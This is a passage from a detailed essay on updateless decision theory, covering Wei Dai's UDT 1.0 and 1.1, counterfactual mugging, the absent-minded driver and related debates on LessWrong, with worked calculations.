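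A variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill tests how far such a commitment goes. Two transparent boxes stand in front of you, and you must take one. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter and leave you with, say, three hours of cleaning. The predictor put a live bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb. A policy of taking the left-hand box even when you see a bomb in it almost always saves you the cleaning, and the chance that it kills you is about 1 in 10²⁴. Even if you count death as equal to a trillion hours of cleaning, the expected loss is 10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁻¹² hours, far less than three. An updateless agent with these values therefore takes the left-hand box, although it can see the bomb and will burn to death.

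Critics of FDT consider this a decisive objection. Calling the act a kept commitment makes it more understandable, since people do sometimes die for promises, but it doesn't explain why you should keep this one. Nobody else is relying on it, and the predictor has already made its mistake. The proposal also has the timing problem, because a person who reasons causally has no motive to include predictions that were complete before they made the commitment. To include those, they need a reason to care about their answer's connection to a prediction they can't affect, and UDT was meant to supply that reason.

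### Caring about this copy

Another explanation of the refusal is that the payer and the refuser want different things. Before the toss, you care about your money in both outcomes, but after tails you care only about the money you have here. The second kind of preference is called indexical because it can be stated only with words such as "I", "here" and "now".

Preferences that depend on which person you are can cause dynamic inconsistency even when everyone involved exists. Suppose someone copies you tonight, and the copies wake up in a red room and a green room. The one in the red room can pay $100 to give the one in the green room $10,000. Tonight you care about both and would gladly commit to paying. Tomorrow, in the red room, you may care only about the person in the red room and refuse. Your preferences have changed because you learned which copy you are, though you still know the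 other copy exists.

UDT 1.0 has no way to represent this change. Its utility function takes as input the complete histories of the world programs, which don't indicate which person is "me", so the agent can't have a preference for whichever copy it turns out to be. It can still value some copies more than others. For example, it could care only about whoever wakes in the red room, but it would have the same preference when it woke in the green room, and would give up its own money for the other copy.

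The same limit applies to Omega's game. An updateless agent can care less about the heads world than about the tails world. If it weights heads by *w* and tails by 1 − *w*, paying is worthwhile when 10,000*w* is more than 100(1 − *w*), so it refuses only if *w* is below 1/101. But an agent with a weight that low would also have declined to commit before the toss. The ordinary refuser wanted to commit then and refuses now, and no fixed *w* produces both choices.

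The dispute between CDT and UDT seems to be partly about values in cases where one version of you pays so that another can benefit. But values don't explain the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where a TDT agent that cares nothing for the copy still cooperates for its own sake. A difference in values also doesn't make the refuser's position stable, because if you know tonight that tomorrow you will care only about one room, you have a reason to bind yourself or change your preferences before you fall asleep.

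Dai counts this among the unsolved problems. Indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and UDT "solves" the problem (the quotation marks are Dai's) by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. The designer of an AI might leave such values out. But people do seem to have them, and it isn't clear that the person in the red room has a reason to give them up just because an earlier self would have wished to remove them.

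## The August 2009 proposal: how UDT 1.0 computes a decision

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y, its decision. It can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be. Dai therefore begins by asking what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other string Z.

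### From copies of S to programs that resemble it

The most immediate consequences are in other programs. If a program calls S as a subroutine and passes it X, that program receives Y. Someone who knows the rest of its code can then trace how it would have run differently with Z. Dai called these differences the computational consequences of Y. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running S. The whole game is then a short program:

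```
prediction = S(X)
if prediction is "one box": box B holds 1,000,000
otherwise: box B holds 0

choice = S(X)
if choice is "one box": payoff = box B
otherwise: payoff = box B + 1,000
```

The program calls S twice with the same input, so it gets the same answer both times. If S returns "one box", the payoff is 1,000,000, and if it returns "both boxes", the payoff is 1,000. The payoff of 1,001,000 that tempts a CDT agent would require S to give different answers to the same input.

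A predictor may also use some other program that behaves like S. Dai's second and wider class, logical consequences, covers programs that never call S but still depend on what it returns. Suppose a program P′ calls a different subroutine, S′, with input X. Dai mentions several ways in which S′ might be related to S:

- S′ always returns the same output as S, perhaps because someone has rewritten S in another programming language. Choosing Y then affects P′ exactly as if P′ had called S.
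- S′ returns only the first bit of S's output. If the first bit of Y means "one box" or "both boxes" and the second means "say thank you" or "stay silent", only the first affects P′.
- S′ agrees with S on some inputs. Choosing Y affects P′ if X is one of them.

UDT 1.0 handles algorithmic similarity with one rule for copies, simulations and predictors. A program counts to the extent that a different output from S would imply a different result in that program. Dai's 2001 oracle searched only for instances of itself, so it would have missed a psychologist's forecast. UDT 1.0 can include the forecast if it depends on what S returns. But Dai gave no way to measure partial similarity, which matters most when different people wrote the two programs.

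By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it always agrees with S, or whether it has any other given nontrivial property of input-output behavior. A commenter on Dai's post suggested avoiding this difficulty by representing the predictor as a labeled "oracle" that returns the agent's future output. The agent would then only have to insert each possible answer wherever the label appears. Dai objected that an AI that met Omega in real life would not know to model it with such a label. He thought an AI had to judge other programs by methods that are sometimes wrong, and so needed a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

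### World programs and the formula

To apply this to physical consequences, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object in which S is embedded. Because the agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, its designer gives it a list of world programs and a utility function over how all of them run.

| Symbol | Meaning |
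|---|---|
| **S** | The agent's decision algorithm |
| **X** | The input S has received |
| **Y** | An output S could return |
| **P₁, P₂, …** | The world programs the agent cares about |
| **E₁, E₂, …** | A possible execution history for each program, meaning a full record of how it runs |
| **U** | The utility of a complete list of histories |
| **P_Y** | The probability of a list of histories if S returns Y on input X |
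| **Y\*** | The output S actually returns |

The decision rule is:

Y\* = the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

For each possible output, the agent assigns a probability to every list of histories, multiplies that probability by the list's utility and adds up the results. It returns the output with the highest total. The probabilities come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The candidate output affects only these probabilities, since the utility function U stays the same.

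In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister makes the dependence clearer by writing the probability as M(X, Y, E), where E is the list of histories. For every pair of X and Y, these probabilities must add up to 1. McAllister notes that the module doesn't strictly need the complete source code of the world programs, only enough information about them to estimate how they might run for each response S could give.

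The formula contains no P(X), the probability of receiving the input. The agent uses X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but receiving X does not remove any program from the list or change U.

There are two kinds of uncertainty here. A deterministic world program has only one actual history, but the agent may not be able to work out what it is, and P_Y represents this uncertainty. Uncertainty about which program is the real universe goes into U. If the value of what happens in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, the utility function can take the form

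U = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

The weights then serve as prior probabilities, although they can also represent how much the agent cares about each world, as Dai had proposed in 2001. Some preferences don't fit this form. Suppose someone wants a rare book to survive in at least one world and cares much less about a second surviving copy. The value of saving the book in one world then depends on whether it survives in the others, so U has to apply to the whole list of histories.

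### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example is Nesov's counterfactual mugging. His code swaps heads and tails, so Omega asks for $100 after *heads* and may pay $10,000 after *tails*. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S("heads") and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program uses Omega's prediction function to predict S's output for the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is "give $100".

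If Omega is a perfect predictor and utility equals money, the balances are:

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give $100** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Refuse** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Once S has received "heads", an updating agent looks only at the first column of balances and refuses. UDT 1.0 still gives the tails run a weight of 1/2, so it compares $5,050 with $100 and pays.

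Omega doesn't need to be perfect. Let *r* be the probability that its prediction is right, and assume this is the same for payers and refusers. The expected balances are then:

Give $100: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*r*) = 50 + 5,000*r*

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − *r*)) = 5,100 − 5,000*r*

Paying is better when 10,000*r* is greater than 5,050, which means an accuracy above 50.5%.

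Dai states the condition slightly differently, requiring that paying make a favorable prediction more likely by a large enough margin. The required margin is one percentage point, because paying costs $50 on average and each percentage point added to the chance of a favorable prediction is worth $50. This version is more general because it covers predictors whose accuracy differs between payers and refusers. An Omega that always predicts payment would be right about every payer, but S should refuse to pay it because S's answer doesn't affect the prediction.

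The module has to estimate this margin by examining Omega's prediction function, which Dai did not write out. If the function runs S("heads"), the favorable prediction is a computational consequence of paying. If Omega uses a shortcut, any link between paying and the prediction is one of logical consequence, and the module has to work out how strong it is.

### Bayesian behavior without updating

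Dai's second example shows that UDT 1.0, which never updates, can still behave as if it had updated on its experience. In a small version of the example, an urn contains one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws both, and before each draw S states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red. The score is log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white. S's goal is the highest average total score.

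There are two possible worlds, red first and white first, each with weight 1/2. Before the first draw the history is empty, and S receives this input in both worlds. Its prediction contributes

0.5 × log₂ *q* + 0.5 × log₂(1 − *q*)

to the average, which is highest at *q* = 0.5. Suppose the first ball is red. Only the red-first world gives S the input "red", and the next ball there is white. The prediction therefore contributes 0.5 × log₂(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0. The white-first world keeps its weight of 1/2, but nothing S returns on the input "red" can change the score there, so that world cancels out of the comparison.

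The same method works for larger urns. Among the worlds that produce a given history, let *a* be the total weight of those in which the next ball is red and *b* the total weight of those in which it is white. S chooses *q* to maximize *a* log₂ *q* + *b* log₂(1 − *q*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This is the conditional probability that Bayes' theorem gives. Bayesian updating divides by the total weight of the worlds that fit the history, and here maximizing the score produces the same division.

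Dai used five red balls and five white ones. After a red ball, *a* is 1/2 × 4/9 and *b* is 1/2 × 5/9, so the prediction is 4/9. His sample run starts with predictions of 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375 and ends with a total score of about −7.98. The best predictions give this total for every order of drawing, because the 252 possible color sequences are equally likely and −log₂ 252 is about −7.98.

Dai suggested that S could find the right predictions by deduction. It could also generate many random functions from histories to predictions, calculate each one's average score and use the best. This random search compares whole functions, as UDT 1.1 does, while the UDT 1.0 formula considers one input at a time. Comparing whole functions and considering one input at a time give the same predictions here because each history adds a separate term to the score.

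UDT 1.0 agrees with Bayesian updating if there is the same kind of separation between worlds, so that S's output on X has no effect in worlds where S doesn't receive X. In counterfactual mugging, S's output on "heads" affects the run where the coin lands tails, so UDT 1.0 and an updating agent disagree.

Yudkowsky pointed out a stranger result. Suppose a fair coin is flipped. If it lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. If you see red, UDT 1.0 has you bet on the coin at even odds, because S receives the input "red" once in each world. A ticket that costs *c* dollars and pays $1 on tails is worth 0.5(1 − *c*) − 0.5*c* to the person who buys it in the red room, so the break-even price is 50 cents. The copies in green rooms receive a different input and have no effect on the bet. If you instead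 regarded yourself as a random person from whichever world is real, you would be almost certain of tails, because after heads nearly everyone sees green. Yudkowsky called accepting UDT 1.0's answer "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", but thought the argument from reflective consistency might require it.

### What Dai left blank

Dai said in the comments that his proposal had "huge gaps". The largest was the mathematical intuition module. He had little idea how to handle uncertainty about mathematics systematically, and was not sure that maximizing expected utility made sense in that context. He included it in the formula as a placeholder.

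The choice of module can change the decision. Suppose one module assigns the same probability *p* to a favorable prediction by Omega whatever S returns. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000*p* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*p*, so the agent refuses. Another agent with the same formula, world programs and utility function will pay if its module accounts for the connection between the prediction and what S returns. UDT 1.0 therefore determines a decision only after someone specifies how the module reasons.

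One attempt to fill the gap replaces intuition with proof. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each available act for a proof that the act would lead to that outcome. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, with the payoffs given earlier, it finds no genuine proof that either act leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. It needs no separate procedure for locating its copies, because a proof about the whole environment takes them into account.

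This method requires a definite outcome, whereas UDT 1.0 must handle probabilities. It also requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so it defines an ideal choice and is not a practical program. The method can also fail when it evaluates another agent's options. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the other agent's code always returns Low. The statement "if the agent chooses Medium, the payoff is 3" is then provable, because it is provably false that the agent chooses Medium. If the method considers Medium before High, it will wrongly identify Medium as the best act. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this error does not arise when the method evaluates its own options, but they find the failure on other agents troubling.

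Dai's second open problem is to translate human preferences into preferences over programs. People care about things like friends and headaches, but a program for a physical universe might describe particles and fields. The designer would have to assign utilities to the program's execution histories so that, for example, fewer headaches mean higher utility. The translation would have to work for every program that might be our universe, including programs with unfamiliar physics.

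Dai's third example is set in the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, where every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai suggests representing an agent's preferences by a utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory. The agent would then try to "optimize" mathematics itself, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. A commenter asked why Dai brought in such a difficult case before the theory had handled simpler ones satisfactorily. Dai answered that he wanted to show how much work was left.

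### Is "if S returns Y" a conditional or a counterfactual?

The formula also leaves open what it means to suppose that S returns Y. In a 2009 discussion of TDT, Yudkowsky illustrated the issue with President Kennedy's assassination. If you learn that Lee Harvey Oswald *did not* shoot Kennedy, you should conclude that someone else did. But if Oswald *had not* shot him, on the usual account nobody would have. The first is an ordinary conditional, which you evaluate by adding information to what you already believe, while the second is a counterfactual, which you evaluate by changing one fact and working out what would have been different.

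LessWrong's page on UDT favors the conditional reading. It starts from EDT and drops the observation. If *a* is an act, *o* an observation and V the value of the outcome, the rules are:

EDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(V | act = *a*, observation = *o*)

UDT 1.0: choose the *a* that maximizes E(V | act = *a*)

By contrast, riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, classifies UDT 1.0 as using logical counterfactuals. In similar notation, that rule is:

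Choose the *a* that maximizes Σₒ U(*o*) × P(S(X) = *a* □→ *o*)

Here *o* is an outcome, and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", as in Yudkowsky's formula for TDT.

Dai has said that he meant the conditional version. In a comment under riceissa's post, he described UDT as originally "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". He had already called his approach an "evidential" version when he compared it with Yudkowsky's August 2009 outline of TDT. In 2019 he still thought conditioning was simpler and more elegant, and knew of no compelling argument for causal graphs. Soares recalled that this disagreement was one reason Dai declined to be listed as a co-author of the FDT paper.

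But the short formula on LessWrong can mislead if "act" is read as a physical event. In Dai's mugging program, the AI hands over $100 only after heads, so conditioning on that event would imply that the coin landed heads. The agent would then give tails no weight, as if it had updated. UDT 1.0 avoids this if it conditions on the statement S("heads") = "give $100". That statement is about what a piece of code returns, so it can be true even when the coin lands tails. Dai explained that he needed logical uncertainty to define what it means to condition on one's own decision.

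The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if one separates two choices, as Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in reply to riceissa. A theory can suppose a physical act or the output of an algorithm, and it can make the supposition by conditioning or by a causal intervention:

| | Physical act | Output of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning** | EDT | UDT 1.0, as Dai intended it |
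| **Causal intervention** | CDT | TDT and FDT |

Both readings of UDT 1.0 belong in the right-hand column. The published formula doesn't require either one, because P_Y is whatever the mathematical intuition module returns.

Conditioning on an output can still lead to odd inferences. Suppose you know that you cross a road only when it is safe. If you then suppose that you cross, you can infer that the road is safe, but that is no reason to cross when a truck is coming. The agent described earlier makes the same kind of mistake when it supposes that it picks an option worth 6 and infers that the option must be worth at least 7.

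Dai thought UDT 1.0 could avoid this mistake by separating prediction from evaluation. While predicting, the agent may assume that the option worth 6 is best, since this could help it predict a similar agent. It then drops the assumption and applies its utility function to the predicted history, in which it receives 6. Dai acknowledged that his answer assumed the module would replace S with the supposed output when running the world program. Yudkowsky wanted formal rules about which inferences an agent may draw, and thought causal graphs supplied them.

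A later example by Demski, in *The Happy Dance Problem*, shows that the difficulty remains even without uncertainty about mathematics. An agent might receive some money, and if it does, it can do an embarrassing dance. It gets nothing without the money, $1,000 if it receives the money and doesn't dance, and $900 if it does dance. It assigns these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
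|---|---|---|
| **No money** | 0.5 | $0 |
| **Money, no dance** | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| **Money and dance** | 0.4 | $900 |

Conditioning on "either I get no money or I dance" removes only the second outcome. The probability of getting money and dancing becomes 0.4/0.9, and the expected utility is $400. Conditioning on "either I get no money or I don't dance" removes the third outcome, so the expected utility is 0.1/0.6 × $1,000, or about $167. The agent decides to dance, although dancing does nothing except cost it $100. In this calculation, refusing to dance counts as evidence that no money will arrive.

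More accurate self-knowledge doesn't necessarily help. If the agent is certain that it will dance whenever it gets the money, conditioning on not dancing leaves only the outcome with no money. Dancing then looks better, at $450 compared with $0, so the agent dances and its belief about itself is correct.

In a comment on *The Happy Dance Problem*, Dai said he would have written the relevant statement as S('M') = 'H', meaning that S returns "dance" on the input "money". If this is independent of whether the money arrives, dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and not dancing is worth $500, so the agent doesn't dance. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, S's answer is connected to the money because part of Omega's computation analyzes S. Dai's notation identifies the right statement to condition on but doesn't supply the probabilities, and Dai guessed that a correct theory of logical uncertainty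 would reveal the connection. Demski's notation for what the code does on different inputs gives the same results, but he pointed out that someone still has to specify how those outputs relate to everything else.

UDT 1.0 can calculate ordinary conditional probabilities only while the agent remains uncertain about its own output. If the agent becomes certain that S(X) is not Y, conditioning on S(X) = Y requires dividing by zero, the same problem an EDT agent faces when it is certain of its own act. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something it does not return, and how this would affect other algorithms. They consider it possible that no satisfactory general answer exists.

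### The 2013 dispute about agent and world

In 2013 Yudkowsky criticized UDT for dividing the universe into an environment and an algorithm in a "Cartesian bubble". He had in mind a universe program that takes the agent as an argument, which makes the agent a separate part. He thought TDT should do better, though he acknowledged that it also lacked a good algorithm for working out logical consequences.

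Dai was puzzled because he had designed UDT to move away from this kind of division. He saw it in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that exchanges signals with an environment but is not part of it. In UDT, the world program contains S, and the agent has to find out where its output matters. Slepnev added that in the later proof-based versions, neither the universe program nor the agent program takes arguments. The agent knows the code of both but is not told in advance which part of the universe it is.

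Yudkowsky replied that a large computation containing discrete copies of S still seemed different from a graph that also includes processes merely correlated with the agent. Dai pointed him to the 2009 post's paragraph on logical consequences, which gives examples such as a program that returns only the first bit of S's output or one that agrees with S on some inputs. Dai saw no reason for UDT to handle such cases worse than TDT if both found logical consequences the same way. Another participant imagined a universe that begins as a simple pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid world with fixed rules, and eventually evolves a structure equivalent to the agent. UDT could apply there even though nobody had inserted the agent.

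Dai was right that UDT 1.0's definition neither places the agent outside the world nor limits its influence to exact copies. But it describes a decision as a step from input X to output Y, while a physical computer also affects its surroundings as it runs. Yudkowsky had noted in 2009 that the transistors in an agent's computer exert gravity on everything around them while the agent is still calculating. The agent can't simulate these effects exactly in advance, because they depend on calculations it has not yet done. Supposing that S outputs a different Y also doesn't specify how long S took or how much heat it produced. The world program includes such effects, so the module again has to estimate them.

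### Who contributed what

In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky congratulated Dai for recognizing that a decision's consequences are the consequences of a logical program having a particular output, which Yudkowsky regarded as the key insight behind TDT, his own unpublished theory. He also thought Dai might have solved counterfactual mugging, which TDT could not handle. Dai replied that Nesov, who had invented the problem, also deserved the credit for solving it without updating. Dai took credit for understanding Nesov's idea and restating it more clearly.

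Nesov said he had been discussing the approach for months and did not consider it especially new, since it applied ordinary expected utility to a whole strategy. Another commenter said that he and a colleague had found a similar rule about four months before Nesov's post, but had not thought it central enough to write up properly. Gary Drescher pointed out a related case in *Good and Real*. He had argued there that one should give up $1,000 even on seeing that the large box is empty, for the sake of a reward one would have received if a random event had turned out differently. Drescher thought Nesov's version was simpler and its analysis more formal.

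Yudkowsky at first called the theory "Dai's decision theory", but compromised on "Nesov-Dai decision theory" because both Dai and Nesov seemed to think Nesov's idea was the important one. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* also credits Dai and Nesov as co-inventors. Soares and Fallenstein credit Dai and Yudkowsky with independently discovering that an agent should consider changing the logical output of its algorithm.

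Dai said in 2026 that the 2009 post was partly a guess at Yudkowsky's idea, so the word "independently" needs some qualification. Yudkowsky's hints had also led Dai to connect decision theory with AI safety. But in February 2001, long before those hints, Dai had described an oracle that chooses one answer for all its instances. When he looked back at that message in 2009, he thought he had already had the "essential idea" in 2001 but had not taken it very far. He had been less interested in AI then, and had expected that an AI could work out such ideas for itself.

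Nesov therefore deserves the main credit for the case against updating in counterfactual mugging. Before Dai's post, Yudkowsky had treated Newcomb's problem as a choice of a computation's output, and Dai had used a similar idea for copies in 2001. Dai devised the algorithm that combines these ideas, with its world programs, execution histories and utility function.

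## Two copies that must choose differently: the flaw in UDT 1.0 and its repair

In February 2010, six months after publishing this algorithm, Dai found a simple problem that it can get wrong. The published rule compares outputs only for the input the agent has received. When working through examples, however, Dai had often looked for the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then returned its output for the input received. Dai had assumed the published rule would lead an agent to the best mapping anyway, because the rule takes account of the logical connections between the agent's instances.

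In the new problem, Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Both copies run the same algorithm S and care about the total, so choosing differently is worth $20.

### Why both copies can choose A

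Copy 1 must work out what S(1) = "A" implies about S(2). Suppose it implies that S(2) is also "A". By symmetry, S(1) = "B" then implies S(2) = "B", so the agent expects to get nothing whatever it does. Dai thought this was clearly wrong. Suppose instead that S(1) = "A" implies S(2) = "B", and S(1) = "B" implies S(2) = "A". Now both options seem to win, so the agent is indifferent and might as well return "A". But the other copy reasons the same way on input 2 and also returns "A", so they get nothing.

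Adding uncertainty does not help if the agent treats the two options alike. If the other copy chooses differently with probability *d*, whichever option the agent takes, then each option is worth 20*d*. The options tie for every value of *d*, and a tie-breaking rule such as "take the first option" leads both copies to choose A. If each copy tosses a coin instead, they succeed only half the time.

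One reader solved the problem by noticing that 1 goes naturally with A and 2 with B, and hoping that the copy would do the same. Dai replied that the question was whether an algorithm could reach the right answer by considering only the logical connection between its own outputs.

### Choosing a policy first

UDT 1.1 puts the input aside and compares policies. There are four of them here:

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total payoff |
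|---|---|---|---|
| **S₁** | A | A | $0 |
| **S₂** | B | B | $0 |
| **S₃** | A | B | $20 |
| **S₄** | B | A | $20 |

S₃ and S₄ are tied, so the agent needs a fixed rule for ties, such as taking the first policy on the list. Both copies then select S₃. Copy 1 looks up the output for 1 and returns "A", and copy 2 looks up the output for 2 and returns "B". The same kind of tie-breaking rule made the copies fail under UDT 1.0, but it is harmless here because both tied policies work.

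McAllister writes the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here M(f, E) is the probability of the execution histories E if the agent implemented *f*. The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest expected utility and, on input X, returns f\*(X). Unlike M(X, Y, E) in UDT 1.0, M(f, E) doesn't depend on the input received, so an agent that remembers f\* only has to calculate it once.

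A suitable mathematical intuition module can also make UDT 1.0 win. Suppose the module treats each copy's choice as independent of the other's and expects copy 1 to choose A with probability 0.51 and copy 2 to choose B with probability 0.51. Copy 1 then values A at $10.20 and B at $9.80, copy 2 has the opposite preference, and they succeed. But if the module expects both copies to choose A with probability 0.51, both choose B and fail. When such a solution came up on LessWrong, Nesov objected that the module is supposed to be a general method of reasoning about programs. Picking its answers to suit one game assumes the conclusion the agent is meant to reach.

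A variant on LessWrong's page about UDT shows that UDT 1.0 can fail even without a tie. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to choosing $10 in the other case, and suppose it treats this as independent of its present choice. Then choosing $10 has an expected value of 10*p* and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − *p*), so $10 looks better if *p* is above 2/3. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects itself to choose $10 will do so whichever way the coin lands, which confirms its expectation and gets it $10 instead of $20. UDT 1.1 compares the policy "always $20" with "always $10" and chooses $20.

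### The absent-minded driver

In both examples, the agent's instances receive different inputs. In the absent-minded driver, a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, one agent acts twice and receives the same input each time. A driver is on a highway with two exits that look identical, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

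If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he never leaves, he gets 1. He can do better by randomizing at each exit. If he continues with probability *p*, he leaves at the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The derivative, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the policy is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both recommend this policy, because with only one input, choosing an output (here, a probability) is the same as choosing a policy.

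The puzzle is that the driver may want to change his mind when he sees an exit. Under the best policy he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so 3/5 of the exits he sees are first exits. Suppose he uses this figure to choose a new *p* for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first exit, the new *p* is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p. The average is

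3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at *p* = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at each exit averages only 1. His mistake resembles the double counting in the coin bet with copies. He counts the choice at the second exit once as part of the plan he makes at the first, and again as a choice he might be making now.

The 3/5 probability of being at the first exit gives him no reason to abandon the plan if he evaluates only the present choice and assumes he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Continuing is then worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he is indifferent.

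*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses one model from standard game theory to describe both the driver and Dai's copies (cousin_it is Slepnev's username on LessWrong). The model represents a problem as a tree in which a single player moves at various points. An information set is a group of points that the player cannot tell apart, so the player must follow the same rule at all of them. The driver has one information set containing both exits. Dai's copies become one player who moves twice, with one information set for "told 1" and another for "told 2". A strategy gives a rule for every information set, and the solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility. In these cases UDT 1.1 is therefore the ordinary way to solve a game with one forgetful player. The model does not represent uncertainty about mathematics, so it does not replace the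 mathematical intuition module.

The solution to the driver's problem depends on what kind of randomness is available. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in the comments that a player might randomize once, over complete strategies, or separately at every move. Randomizing once never helps in a game with one player, so the driver would get at most 1 that way. Garrabrant at first doubted that separate random choices were realistic for a deterministic agent, since the same program in the same situation should return the same output. cousin_it replied that it seems reasonable to let the driver flip a coin at each exit. Garrabrant accepted this, but noted that some agents have no coin. If Omega puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts a deterministic program will *not* pick, the program can never win the dollar without an outside source of randomness.

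### When everyone has the same utility function

The driver's indifference at each exit is an instance of a general result. Slepnev observed in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (2018) that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives everyone the highest possible expected utility. If one player could gain by switching alone from the combination of policies with the highest expected utility, the switch would benefit everyone, because they all have the same utility function. The new combination would then have a higher expected utility than the highest possible, which is a contradiction.

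Dai had found a case of this in July 2002, when *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) reduced the television puzzle to two copies. If both choose the option that gets the original a television and a stereo, neither has a reason to switch. Both choosing the other option may also be an equilibrium, but Dai thought the copies could coordinate on the better equilibrium, beforehand or implicitly.

The converse of Slepnev's result is false. As in Dai's 2002 framework, an agent that only checks whether it could improve its own move may stay at a worse equilibrium, such as choosing $10 on both sides of the coin. UDT 1.1 searches all policies, so it finds the better equilibrium.

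Slepnev thought the result might make UDT usable in real life. He had told people for years that it was not, because an agent would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. With a shared utility function, each player could follow the simplest equilibrium that is best for everyone, and keep to it however their beliefs change during the game. The other players would not need the same source code, because none of them could gain by cheating.

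A commenter objected that this may not be your best choice if the others are doing something else. In Dai's problem, if your partner always chooses A, you should choose B whatever your number is. Slepnev agreed that the result at most justifies *assuming* that the others use UDT, and said he was very unsure about the idea. Ties are also more of a problem without shared code. If player 1 follows S₄ and player 2 follows S₃, both choose B and get nothing, although each selected one of the best policies.

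Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what UDT 1.1 adds. In one of Slepnev's examples, an experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each of them which of two buttons to press. The instructions may differ. Alice and Bob each win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other person does, so there is only one equilibrium. The commenter saw no difficulty for UDT 1.0, since an agent would obey unless it believed that doing so made the other less likely to obey.

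Slepnev was thinking of a proof-based version of UDT 1.0. When told "press button 1", it searches for a proof that the payoff will be a certain amount if every instance given that instruction obeys. Such a proof is hard to find because the other player may have been told to press button 2. UDT 1.1 can instead prove what follows from the policy "obey, whatever the instruction". Both of them are partly right, because UDT 1.0 solves this game if its module makes sensible guesses about the other player, but nothing in Dai's formula guarantees that it will.

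Slepnev's result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because there the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. With the payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium when each player cares only about their own payoff. It would be one if both cared about the total, since the total would fall from 4 to 3 if one player defected.

Dai had run into the same limit in 2002 with an "Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma". Two prisoners have forgotten which of them is A and which is B. Each gets one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. Each prisoner still knows that defecting against a cooperator would shorten their own sentence. Dai noted that someone who considered themselves to be both prisoners would cooperate, and at the time he counted this against the idea.

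An agent using UDT 1.0 can still cooperate with an exact copy, but only because of the logical connection between the players. The equilibrium argument had seemed to make that connection unnecessary. Slepnev found it "a bit worrying" that his result doesn't cover even the perfectly symmetrical dilemma. He still thought this was the right place to draw the line between decision theory and game theory, and that problems between players with different utilities belong to game theory.

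### The number of policies

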